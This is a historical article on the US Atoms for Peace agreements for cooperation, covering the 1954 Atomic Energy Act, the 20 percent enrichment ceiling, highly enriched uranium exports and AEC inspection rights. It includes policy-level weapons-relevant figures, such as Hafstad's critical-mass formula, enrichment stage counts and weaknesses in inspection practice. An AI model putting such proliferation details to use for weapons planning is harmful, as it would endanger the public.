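# Bilateral safeguards in the US Atoms for Peace agreements for cooperation

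## The 1954 Act and the agreements for cooperation

A foreign government must make a bilateral agreement with the United States, called an agreement for cooperation, before it can receive American nuclear fuel or an American reactor. The United States made the first of these in 1955 under Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's program for spreading civil nuclear technology, and by 1958 it had them with 40 countries. The partner received uranium, equipment and training. In return it promised not to use any of this for weapons, and it usually gave American officials some right to check. Safeguards are records, reports, inspections and similar checks meant to detect diversion, which is the removal of material or the use of a reactor for a purpose the agreement forbids. They are bilateral when the supplying state carries them out in the receiving state. From 1963 the International Atomic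 Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna took over most of this work from the United States.

### Why the same materials serve power and weapons

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. Only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a slow neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, it usually splits the nucleus, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, while a bomb brings together enough nearly pure uranium-235, fast enough, for the reaction to grow out of control.

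Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In the 1950s American plants did this by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Power reactors of the usual American design use uranium enriched to a few percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. Most of the work of reaching 90 percent is done at low enrichment, because most of the uranium-238 is removed there. If a plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, then by the industry's standard measure, each kilogram of uranium-235 in 4 percent fuel has already taken about three fifths of the separating work needed to reach 90 percent. At 20 percent, where uranium starts to count as highly enriched, it has taken about nine tenths.

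Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel also makes plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and turns within days into plutonium-239, which sustains a chain reaction much as uranium-235 does. The amount of plutonium depends mainly on the reactor's power and on how much uranium-238 the fuel contains. Willrich (1966) reported in *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* that the Yankee plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, an early commercial reactor of about 185,000 kilowatts, could make more than 100 kilograms a year. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

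Plutonium in used fuel cannot be used in a bomb until it is chemically separated. This separation is called reprocessing, and it involves dissolving the intensely radioactive fuel behind heavy shielding. A utility might reprocess fuel to recycle it, and a weapons program does so to obtain plutonium, but the same kind of plant serves both purposes.

A supplier has to keep track of both the uranium it ships and the plutonium that forms inside it. American law classes plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as "special nuclear material", and natural uranium and thorium as "source material". The distinction mattered in practice because a reactor can run on natural uranium if heavy water or graphite slows its neutrons, so a country that built one did not need American enrichment.

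### From secrecy to the 1954 Act

For most of the decade after 1945, Washington shared very little of this. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would exchange basic science with other nations but withhold knowledge of industrial uses until effective safeguards existed. Willrich traces Section 10 of the first American atomic statute, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, to that declaration. In the Act's preamble, Congress conceded that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society.

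The 1946 Act also created the two American bodies most important to the agreements, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The AEC was a civilian agency under five commissioners whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. It made the country's nuclear weapons, owned its enriched uranium and plutonium, and later promoted civil nuclear power at home and abroad. It negotiated the agreements for cooperation with the State Department, and its own staff carried out the inspections. The Joint Committee, with members from both houses of Congress, oversaw the AEC. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

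Secrecy did not preserve the American lead for long. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's licensing work, attributes Eisenhower's change of policy to Soviet advances in nuclear weapons and commercial competition from Canada and Britain. On December 8, 1953, he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would place part of its uranium stockpile under a new international agency and help other countries use the atom for medicine, farming and electricity. The network of bilateral agreements came out of the legislation that followed and was in place before the agency.

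Eisenhower signed that legislation, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, on August 30. The Atomic Energy Commission (1955) described it as the first complete revision of its charter since 1946. The AEC could now supply special nuclear material for research and power reactors abroad, help design and build them, and exchange some classified information on civil uses. The AEC was soon negotiating bilateral agreements, while the State Department was still working out the form of the international agency with other governments.

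### What Section 123 required

Section 123 of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) sets the conditions for agreements for cooperation, which is why people still call them "123 agreements". Section 54 let the AEC send special nuclear material to another country only under such an agreement. Section 124 allowed the President to join an international "atomic pool", but nothing could pass through it without an agreement for cooperation.

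The AEC had to begin by sending the President a proposed text, with its recommendation. The text had to state the terms, duration and scope of the cooperation. It also had to contain these guaranties from the partner:

- that it would maintain the "security safeguards and standards" set out in the agreement;
- that it would not use the material for atomic weapons, for research on them, or for any other military purpose;
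- that it would not pass material or secret data to unauthorized persons, or let them leave its jurisdiction, except as the agreement allowed.

The President then had to approve the text and find in writing that the agreement would promote American security and pose no "unreasonable risk" to it. Finally, the agreement had to be before the Joint Committee for thirty days while Congress was in session, not counting adjournments of more than three days by either house. Congress did not have to vote on the agreement, so members who opposed it had to persuade the AEC to drop it or pass a law to block it.

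The first agreement was with Turkey. Eisenhower (1955) announced his approval on May 3, 1955, in his *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*, and said that the text would go promptly to the Joint Committee. According to the State Department's *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses* (1955), the two governments signed the agreement on June 10, and it took effect the same day.

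Section 123 did not require inspection. Congress asked foreign governments only for promises, including a guaranty about "security safeguards and standards", whose content it left to each agreement. The same statute was stricter with Americans. Domestic licensees could hold special nuclear material only if the United States kept title to it, and an Inspection Division within the AEC checked whether contractors and licensees were complying. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the AEC could order entry into a plant to take material back.

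The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955) was signed by Israel and the United States on July 12, 1955. The article whose heading attributes its guaranties to the 1954 Act contains only promises to maintain the agreed safeguards, to keep the material from military use, and not to transfer it without permission. The duties that let American officials check compliance are in the preceding article, among the terms the two governments negotiated. They include keeping operating records, submitting annual reports, and giving access to AEC representatives who ask to observe the fuel and the reactor.

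Because the AEC negotiated inspection rights and was not bound by a statutory requirement, it could ask more of some partners than of others. Its agreements for power reactors carried much wider inspection rights than those for research. A government that disliked inspectors could object during negotiations and again each time its agreement came up for renewal. Israel's agreement ran for only five years. The AEC could also transfer inspection to another body, as it later did with the IAEA, without asking Congress to rewrite Section 123. The section did not require the AEC to use the inspection rights it obtained.

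The Act did not require inspection, but it did require the partner's guaranty that it would maintain the agreed safeguards. Once an agreement provided for inspection, a government that turned inspectors away would have broken that guaranty. Inspection also made it easier for the President to find the risk reasonable. For the few kilograms of uranium in an early research agreement, though, all enriched to 20 percent or less, a President could probably have made the finding on promises alone.

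In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, Congress made inspection by the IAEA, rather than by an American agency, a statutory condition of cooperation. Since then, partners without recognized nuclear-weapon status have had to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and the United States has had to keep the right to demand its exports back if a partner explodes a nuclear device or ends those safeguards.

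*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026) describes the law as of September 2026. Section 123 now lists nine criteria, including American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses the material. The President can waive a criterion, but Congress must then pass a resolution of approval. Other agreements still take effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against them, and the waiting period has grown from 30 days to 90, also counted in days of session.

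### Research agreements and power agreements

The early agreements were of two kinds, research and power. A research agreement covered small reactors that make neutrons for experiments, medical treatment and training. Israel's excluded, by definition, power reactors and reactors designed mainly to make special nuclear material. It also barred any exchange of secret data. The AEC leased the fuel, and the country could have no more than 6 kilograms of uranium-235 at one time, apart from an allowance for fuel that was cooling or in transit. A power agreement covered reactors that generate electricity, which need far more uranium and make far more plutonium, and it generally allowed for research as well. Some agreements did not fit neatly into either kind, and AEC staff regarded the one with France as a compromise between the two.

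*The United States Bilateral Agreements for Co-operation in the Civil Uses* (1957), a paper from that year's meeting of the American Society of International Law, lists the partners in research and power agreements. The 35 research partners included Turkey, Japan, Lebanon and Costa Rica. The eight power partners were Belgium, Canada, Britain, France, Australia, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. The Netherlands and Switzerland appear on both lists.

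US funding helps to explain why the list of research agreements was so long. In June 1955 Eisenhower offered countries in the program half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. The United States had made 26 such grants by the time the most generous funding ended in 1962. Research agreements were also simpler to negotiate because they involved little secret information. That difference narrowed in December 1956, when the AEC declassified nearly all the technology for industrial uses. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) expected the change to let it do much more under unclassified agreements.

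The number of agreements rose quickly and then levelled off. By the end of 1956 the AEC had made 41 agreements with 39 countries. Of these, 32 were in effect, and only four of those covered power. By September 1958, 42 agreements with 40 countries were in effect, 30 for research and 12 for power, and another seven awaited ratification.

*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reports 43 agreements with 41 countries and West Berlin as of June 30, 1959. The AEC and the State Department, which compiled the tally, expected few new partners. Most negotiations were now about amending research agreements to provide more uranium or more highly enriched uranium, or replacing them with power agreements. Willrich counted 39 civil agreements in effect at the end of 1964, including those with two international organizations.

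Despite the number of agreements, little material had gone abroad by 1959. Eisenhower had set aside 50,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for foreign reactors by July 1957, but two years later, according to Lay's memorandum, the United States had distributed 286 kilograms overseas, well under 1 percent of that. American firms had 17 research reactors running abroad and 16 more under construction. The large power reactors and their large stocks of plutonium were still to come, so the AEC had little to inspect when it began its inspections.

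### The international bodies and a timeline

The two international organizations in Willrich's count were the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Eisenhower had proposed the IAEA in his 1953 speech. A conference of 82 nations adopted its statute in New York on October 26, 1956, and it began work in 1957. It could apply safeguards to its own projects, and to national programs when the governments concerned asked it to. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty creating Euratom on March 25, 1957. Euratom's own inspectors check nuclear material in the member states. Each organization had its own agreement for cooperation with the United States, and both agreements came into force in 1959.

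- December 1953: Eisenhower proposes an international atomic agency at the United Nations.
- August 1954: The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 becomes law.
- June 1955: The agreement with Turkey, the first under the new Act, takes effect.
- October 1956: The New York conference adopts the IAEA's statute.
- 1957: Six states sign the Euratom treaty in March, and the IAEA comes into being in July.
- 1959: American agreements with Euratom and the IAEA come into force.
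- September 1963: The United States, Japan and the IAEA sign the first agreement to move inspection from American officials to the IAEA.
- March 1970: The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes into force. Members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards.
- May 1974: India explodes a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.
- January 1975: Congress's reorganization of the atomic agencies takes effect. The AEC ceases to exist, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes over its licensing work.

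## The case for supplying too little to make a bomb

The AEC believed its first foreign customers needed little policing because it sent them too little uranium, at too low an enrichment, to make a weapon. Its international staff made this argument in a February 1965 paper, printed with the hearings in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). The early agreements covered only research reactors and small amounts of uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. The staff wrote that the agreements therefore contained, to a degree, a "self-implementing" safeguards system. They considered the AEC's right to observe the fuel and the reactor entirely adequate for such equipment.

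The AEC had worked out most of this reasoning before it signed any agreements, so the paper, written ten years after the first ones, is mostly not a rationalization.

### Where the 20 percent ceiling came from

In August 1954 the National Security Council, the President's committee on foreign and military policy, recommended helping other countries build small reactors with uranium of less than weapons quality. Nobody had defined weapons quality. Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), proposed a definition that year in a secret AEC paper, *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*.

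Hafstad began with the physics. Below about 5 percent enrichment, not even an infinite mass of uranium could sustain a nuclear explosion. At 10 percent, according to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, the material was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and Hafstad recommended treating it as safe in any amount. Above 10 percent he proposed to limit the amount. His rule for the least uranium, in kilograms, that could produce a one-kiloton explosion in the most economical type of bomb was

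M = 2 / C^1.7

where C is the fraction of uranium-235. For pure uranium-235, C is 1 and M is 2 kilograms. At 20 percent, C^1.7 is about 0.065 and M is about 31 kilograms. Hafstad recommended that no country hold more than the formula allowed. Even with the full 31 kilograms, he wrote, making a one-kiloton weapon would require "the utmost ingenuity".

Hafstad could have chosen 10 percent enrichment, but 20 percent was better for the reactors. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so a reactor on less enriched fuel needs extra uranium-235 to compensate. Hafstad estimated that a research reactor would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 at 20 percent enrichment than at 93 percent, the usual level in American research reactors. At 10 percent, it might need two or three times as much, and might have to be more powerful and expensive to deliver the same neutrons.

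The 20 percent line was therefore a compromise, and Hafstad meant the limit on quantity to cover the remaining risk. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace how later policymakers kept the enrichment limit but forgot the limit on quantity. In 1980, an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle described 20 percent enrichment as a "fully adequate" barrier to weapons use, without mentioning quantity.

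The drawback of weaker fuel is that it makes more plutonium, because it contains more uranium-238. According to Hafstad's figures, a 30,000-kilowatt test reactor, very large for the time, would make less than 0.02 grams of plutonium a day on 93 percent fuel and 0.6 grams on 20 percent fuel. At the higher rate, it would take about 27 years to make the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. A 5,000-kilowatt reactor, the size that several early customers bought, would take more than 150 years. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, later calculated how much fresh uranium a reactor needs and how much plutonium it makes, for fuels from slightly enriched to weapon-grade, and confirmed that a ceiling just under 20 percent is useful.

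The argument does not apply to power reactors, which the research agreements did not cover. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had objected to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in Geneva in May 1954 that spreading power reactors would increase the material available for weapons.

### Six kilograms of uranium-235

The AEC wrote these limits into Israel's agreement of July 1955, published in the United Nations Treaty Series. The uranium-235 in the American uranium in Israel's custody "shall not at any time be in excess of six (6) kilograms", and the uranium could be enriched "up to a maximum of twenty percent".

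Six kilograms of uranium-235 at 20 percent enrichment is contained in 30 kilograms of uranium, just below Hafstad's threshold of 31. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the AEC took the cap from his formula, although the agreement gives no reason for the number. The cap also keeps the amount below his threshold at lower enrichments. At 10 percent, 6 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in 60 kilograms of uranium, and the threshold is 100.

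Other estimates of a bomb's requirements are much larger. Fasick (1976), testifying to the Senate for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, put the requirement at 20 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Although that category officially begins at 20 percent enrichment, the estimate only makes sense for weapon-grade material, so a country with 30 kilograms of 20 percent uranium did not have enough by this estimate. At 93 percent enrichment, 20 to 30 kilograms contain about 19 to 28 kilograms of uranium-235, three to nearly five times what the AEC allowed Israel.

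The IAEA's benchmark today is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, so Israel's cap was a little under a quarter of the benchmark. Brown and Glaser calculate that the IAEA figure is 4 to 12 times as large as Hafstad's, depending on enrichment. Hafstad assumed an expert designer who would accept a yield of one kiloton, while the first nuclear weapons yielded 15 to 20. The larger figures are more realistic for a government attempting its first bomb, so the early cap left a wide margin.

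The cap had two gaps. The AEC could set the extra allowance for fuel that was cooling or in transit as high as it thought necessary, and the cap counted only American material, so a second supplier could have added to the stock.

### Why buyers could not enrich the fuel further

Someone could, in principle, enrich 20 percent uranium further to make a weapon, with most of the separating work already done. This would have been a serious flaw in the AEC's position for a country with an enrichment plant.

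In 1955 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had a uranium enrichment plant. Enriching uranium from 20 to 90 percent took little further work in total but still needed a long chain of machinery. In gaseous diffusion, each pass through a barrier raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent. Going from 20 to 90 percent multiplies that ratio by 36, from 0.25 to 9, which takes at least about 830 passes in a row. Going from natural uranium to 20 percent multiplies it by about 35 and takes nearly the same number. The chain from 20 to 90 percent handles far less gas, so its pumps and barriers can be smaller, but its builder must still make porous barriers, contain corrosive uranium gas and link hundreds of stages.

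Israel would have gained little by enriching the fuel further. Its whole allowance would have yielded about 6.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium if nothing were lost, and any real plant would have lost some. Using all the fuel this way would also have shut down the reactor it was meant for. A government able to build an enrichment plant could have fed it natural uranium and would not have needed the AEC's 30 kilograms.

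The early limits therefore achieved most of what the AEC claimed for them. Their weakness was that they depended on the AEC continuing to refuse requests for more.

### How the limits loosened

Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, many of them using fuel enriched to 10 percent or less. He thought 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough to start a program of three to fifty reactors. Instead, American firms sold several reactors modeled on the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho. According to Brown and Glaser, a typical one ran at 5,000 kilowatts, and its core held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. One such reactor nearly used up a country's allowance, and two would exceed it.

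The caps rose accordingly. In the summer of 1958 the United States raised Brazil's cap from 6 to 15 kilograms of uranium-235, still at 20 percent enrichment. That amounts to 75 kilograms of uranium, more than twice Hafstad's limit but well below the IAEA's later figure. Israel's cap was 10 kilograms by 1965, when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered renewing its agreement.

Raising the enrichment mattered more. The AEC had already made exceptions in its power agreements. Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands could each receive 6 kilograms at up to 90 percent enrichment for a materials testing reactor, which bombards samples with neutrons to see how they age. Belgium got 8, apparently as a mark of political favor. In April 1958 the AEC turned the exception into a policy of considering highly enriched fuel for materials testing reactors and for research reactors that used up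 to 8 kilograms of uranium-235 per core. Denmark was first, and by the end of September its amended agreement allowed 90 percent fuel in its DR-2 research reactor. Austria had asked for the same.

Researchers wanted highly enriched fuel because it gave them more neutrons from a small core. Reactors of this type used thin plates of uranium mixed with aluminum, and cast mixtures containing more than about 25 percent uranium had proved unsatisfactory. At 93 percent enrichment, a plate needed little enough uranium to stay under that limit. At 20 percent, it needed nearly five times as much uranium to contain the same amount of uranium-235, so makers had to either press uranium oxide powder into the plates, a method that had undergone only limited testing, or make the fuel thicker, which left less room for cooling water. Highly enriched fuel also allowed higher specific power, meaning more heat,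 and so more neutrons, from each kilogram.

Highly enriched fuel offered ordinary research reactors only a modest gain. In a 1954 comparison by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), redesigning the Materials Testing Reactor for 20 percent enriched fuel at the same power reduced its neutron flux (the number of neutrons crossing each square centimeter per second) by only about a seventh. But developing denser low-enriched fuel cost money, and 93 percent enriched fuel was already available. Once the AEC allowed it, the 93 percent fuel became standard, even in reactors that had started on 20 percent.

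By Hafstad's formula, 2.4 kilograms of 90 percent uranium was enough for a one-kiloton weapon. A core with 8 kilograms of uranium-235 held nearly 9 kilograms of such uranium, almost four times as much. One core was still only about a third of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms, so the AEC could defend the policy for a country with a single reactor. However, the 8-kilogram limit applied to each core, while the old 6-kilogram limit had applied to the whole country. Four reactors, or one with a few years' worth of fuel, could give a buyer more than the significant quantity, and a buyer with weapon-grade fuel did not need an enrichment plant. The IAEA estimated in the early 1980s that converting pure, unused highly enriched uranium for a bomb would take 7 to 10 days, and that converting used fuel would take one to three months.

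The AEC would supply the new fuel only to a country whose agreement contained comprehensive safeguards, with the far wider inspection rights that the AEC had developed for power reactors. From then on, a research agreement that provided highly enriched fuel depended on inspectors much as a power agreement did.

### What became of the highly enriched uranium

Exports grew quickly. Brown and Glaser report almost 2.7 metric tons in 1967 alone and a total of almost 18 tons by 1978. GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) gave a different total, more than 16 tons sent to 43 countries. GAO also found the government's central tracking system incomplete and inaccurate. Only about 7 percent of the material had come back as used fuel.

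Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Agencies commenting on the 1982 report said that most of the uranium was in used fuel, that few countries could extract it, and that most had gone to close allies or members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. State Department and arms control officials had been more worried in 1978. They said that fuel that began at 90 percent enrichment is typically still above 80 percent after use, and that a modest chemical facility could recover enough uranium from it for one or more weapons a year. They also warned that thieves or a hostile government might seize it even in the most responsible countries. The 1978 officials had the better technical argument, because several kilograms of 80 percent uranium are much more useful to a bomb maker than anything in the first agreements, whoever holds them.

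Policy had already begun to change. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter required his own approval for any supply of more than 15 kilograms and ruled out significant new commitments except for projects of exceptional merit. In 1978 the Department of Energy began a program to convert research reactors to fuel enriched to 20 percent or, where necessary, 45 percent. The program developed the denser fuels that customers had lacked in the 1950s. Officials told GAO that the conversions would be complete between 1986 and 1988, and that one of the new fuels might suit all but three or four reactors.

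That schedule was decades too optimistic. The program's engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have since helped convert dozens of reactors, but BR2, the high-flux testing reactor at Mol in Belgium, has not yet been converted. In 1958, the United States promised $350,000 toward its construction. The reactor's operator announced only in September 2026 that it had submitted a safety assessment for running on lower-enriched fuel, as gHale (2026) reported in *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*.

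Locating the exported material also proved difficult. In 2011 GAO reported that American agencies, responding to a demand from Congress, had been able in 1993 to verify the location of 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, or under 7 percent. The agencies could not confirm where the rest was, but this did not mean that any of it was missing. They told GAO that comprehensive tracking abroad was unwarranted and impractical, and according to the Arms Control Association the Department of Energy pointed to the IAEA's inspections and reporting. In 2015 GAO identified 11 foreign sites, together holding more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, that American agencies had not visited in over 20 years.

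Efforts to remove highly enriched uranium and plutonium have gone further than efforts to track them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, said in May 2026 that it and its predecessors had removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kilograms of these materials since 1996. The figure includes material that did not come from the United States. The latest shipment removed the last highly enriched uranium from Venezuela's old research reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* describes a similar operation in 2022 that removed more than 30 kilograms from three sites in Japan.

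The 20 percent ceiling is again the norm for new research reactors, without Hafstad's limit on quantity. In 2026 Japan sent back 1.7 metric tons of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent from a single closed research facility, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry*. Hafstad's limit would have allowed the whole country 31 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent.

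## The case for American inspectors

Limits on quantity could not work for power reactors. The Netherlands' 1956 power agreement allowed it to buy 500 kilograms of uranium-235 over ten years, while its research agreement had set the same 6-kilogram cap as Israel's. For power reactor sales, the AEC relied on a right to send its own inspectors.

One reason for using American inspectors was that nobody else could do the job yet. The IAEA had no safeguards system until January 1961, and its rules did not cover reactors producing more than 100,000 kilowatts of heat until February 1964. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1965 that the United States had included safeguards in its own agreements so that Atoms for Peace could start without delay.

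The AEC was also well placed to check its own exports. It had enriched the uranium, knew how much uranium-235 each shipment contained, and usually got the used fuel back, so it had records that the receiving government did not control. The AEC's February 1965 staff paper explains why these independent records mattered. Inside the United States, the AEC could assume that plant managers were loyal and that a thief would be one person or a small group taking a little material. Abroad, it had to allow for a government diverting material with the help of everyone at the plant and presumably keeping false books. Records were a much better control when material passed between countries, because the two countries' books could be compared.

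Seaborg's other argument was commercial. Each time a country chose an American reactor or American fuel, he said, it accepted American safeguards too, and the risk of proliferation fell. Other suppliers asked for less. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001) recounts that Britain sold Italy and Japan power reactors that ran on natural uranium without requiring safeguards on the uranium, and that the Soviet Union applied no official safeguards to its exports. The commercial argument could also justify weaker terms, since strict terms that lost the sale would give the United States no control. In December 1955 an AEC task force concluded that the United States had given little or no thought to preventing diversion from power reactors when courting customers who had easier offers elsewhere.

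### Observing a research reactor

The Netherlands signed a research agreement and a power agreement eleven months apart, and together they show how far the AEC's demands had grown. The research agreement of July 1955, published in the Dutch government's treaty series, the Tractatenblad, as *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten van Amerika* (1955), called for operating records and annual reports, as Israel's did. On request, AEC representatives could "observe from time to time the condition and use of any leased material" and the performance of the reactor that used it.

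The right to inspect allowed little more than looking. The agreement did not mention taking samples or making measurements, and it gave the AEC no say over the reactor's design. It also applied only to leased material and the reactor containing it. If Dutch scientists had put their own natural uranium beside the core, some of it would have turned into plutonium, and neither would have been leased material. According to Ozga, the early American agreements gave little or no control over plutonium made outside the supplied fuel, and the Americans recognized this loophole in 1956.

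Brazil's agreement gave the AEC only these rights for ten years. Then Brazil asked for 93 percent enriched fuel for its 5,000-kilowatt reactor, and in June 1965 Seaborg wrote to President Lyndon Johnson to recommend a new agreement. In the letter, Seaborg called the old provisions "minimal safeguards" and said comprehensive ones would replace them.

### The comprehensive rights

The AEC's comprehensive rights date from the power agreements of 1956. The Dutch agreement, signed on June 22 and published in the Tractatenblad as *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten van Amerika* (1956), lists the safeguards in Article XII and covers reprocessing in Article VII.

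| | Research agreement, 1955 | Power agreement, 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | No right to review it | AEC may review reactors and other relevant equipment |
| Records | Power levels and fuel consumption, with annual reports | Operating records and reports that help account for all covered material |
| Inspectors | May observe the leased material and its reactor | May go wherever the accounting requires and make their own measurements |
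| Plutonium | No express control if made outside the leased fuel | Covered wherever American material or equipment helped to make it |
| Used fuel | Goes back to the AEC unaltered | AEC chooses its own plant or another it accepts for reprocessing |
| Idle material | No provision | AEC may require deposit in storage it designates |

The central right in Article XII gave inspectors "access in the Netherlands to all places and data necessary to account for" the covered material. They could use this access to determine whether the Dutch were complying and "to make such independent measurements as may be deemed necessary". The article applied to American reactors whatever fuel they used, and to Dutch-built reactors that used American fuel. If the Dutch did not correct a breach within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and demand its exports back.

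The AEC later described these rights as slightly stronger than they were. Its 1965 paper says that inspectors had access "at all times", and Ozga likewise describes inspection at any place and any time. The Dutch article does not mention time, and neither does the almost identical article in Brazil's 1965 agreement. The AEC had to consult the Dutch government before naming inspectors, and Dutch officials could insist on accompanying them. The text did not forbid surprise visits, but a government could have used it to argue for a delay.

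The 1965 paper also refers to a right to approve the design of facilities, while the Dutch text lets the AEC "review" the design. The difference was probably small in practice, because the two governments had to agree on the amount and schedule of every sale of enriched uranium. The AEC could therefore have held back fuel for a reactor it considered impossible to safeguard.

A reactor's design affects how easily someone can remove fuel unnoticed. Some reactors have machines that change fuel while the reactor is running, so fuel may move at any time. Others must shut down while workers remove a heavy lid, which gives an inspector who knows of the shutdown a specific event to ask about.

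The right over reprocessing was probably more important than either of these. The AEC's staff reduced the problem of safeguarding a plutonium-producing reactor to making sure that everything irradiated in it, whatever its origin, reached a controlled reprocessing plant. If inspectors could be sure of that, they did not need to know how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Dutch agreement barred anyone from altering used fuel before it reached a plant the AEC accepted. In later agreements, according to Ozga, the United States kept only the power to insist on adequate safeguards during reprocessing.

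Power agreements at first also had a secret annex on physical protection. The United States reviewed each prospective partner's arrangements for guarding classified information and material, and advised on them. Ozga reports that the United States could not win much international support for this approach and had essentially abandoned it by the late 1950s.

Even under the comprehensive rights, a partner could legally keep separated plutonium that it was using for peaceful purposes under safeguards. The AEC's right to order idle material into storage helped only if the AEC could show that the partner had no current civil use for the material.

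### Pursuing material through later generations

"Pursuit" was the AEC's name for the principle that safeguards follow material through every later generation. The Dutch agreement states this principle in a clause covering anything "produced as a result of the use of" American material or equipment.

Suppose a Dutch reactor makes plutonium from American uranium. The Dutch separate the plutonium and use it as fuel in a second reactor, which they built themselves, together with uranium they mined or bought elsewhere. The new plutonium this reactor makes contains no American atoms, but nobody could have made it without the American uranium, so inspectors may follow it too, along with any plutonium made with it in a third reactor.

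Any plutonium made with American equipment or heavy water was also subject to American inspection. This was true even if a country ran an American reactor entirely on British uranium.

How much material pursuit covers depends on the type of reactor. An ordinary power reactor makes roughly 0.6 kilograms of plutonium for each kilogram of fissile material it consumes. If a country consumed 10 kilograms of plutonium this way and kept recycling what it recovered, successive generations would shrink to about 6 kilograms, then 3.6, and so on. A breeder reactor makes more fissile material than it consumes. With a ratio of 1.2, the generations would grow from 10 kilograms to 12, then 14.4, so in principle a single American shipment could bring an ever larger stock under inspection.

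Pursuit worked only as long as someone could trace the material. If a plant dissolved American and other fuel together, the inspectors had to rely on accounting records to determine how much of the resulting plutonium they could follow. A reactor that a country had built and fuelled without any American help was outside the system.

Whether the agreement was still in force also mattered. Israel's research agreement expired on April 11, 1965, before the Joint Committee's thirty days to consider its renewal had run out. Seaborg told the committee that Israel had given an assurance that it would treat the American material and facilities as subject to the agreement's terms. For a few weeks, American rights in Israel rested at least partly on that assurance.

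### An inspection in practice

The AEC described a typical inspection for the Joint Committee in July 1965. It cautioned that practice varied and that most inspections so far had been at research reactors and the plants that made their fuel. The AEC drew up its inspection schedule every six months, based on the amount and kind of material at each site, the type of reactor, and whether the country had a reprocessing plant.

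Inspectors began in Washington by comparing the country's periodic reports with the AEC's own records of its shipments. They listed the differences and noted any processing losses that seemed unusually large. Such a loss could lead to a special inspection.

About three weeks before an inspection, the AEC usually asked the American embassy to notify the host government and suggest an itinerary. The notice was normal diplomatic courtesy and helped ensure that the right people and records were available. It also gave a dishonest government time to remove unreported uranium from a reactor, correct its books or put back any fuel it had taken away intact. A government that had already dissolved the fuel could not put it back, but it could have used the three weeks to prepare imitations.

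On arrival, the inspectors met the embassy's control officer and then usually the national agency responsible for the agreement. If the country kept central records, they checked those first for recent movements of material, so that they could add a stop to the itinerary if necessary. At each site, they compared the local books with both the central records and the AEC's. If all three matched, the country's accounts were consistent with what the AEC had shipped, but material could still be missing, so the inspectors went to look at it.

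Inspectors usually began with unused fuel in cold storage, which they could approach safely. They counted the fuel elements, the assemblies of plates or rods that go into the reactor, and checked their serial numbers against the shipping documents if these listed them. Because a count would not reveal an imitation, they also scanned selected elements with a portable gamma-ray spectrometer, which measures the energies of gamma rays. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. By comparing their intensity with that from a similar sample of known content, the inspectors could estimate how much uranium-235 an element contained.

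The scan could expose an element filled with aluminum or natural uranium. It revealed less about thick fuel, because uranium stops most of these rays within about a millimeter, so an inspector could be measuring little more than the surface. The thin plates in many research reactors were easier to check. Inspectors scanned only some of the elements and could have missed a few imitations among many.

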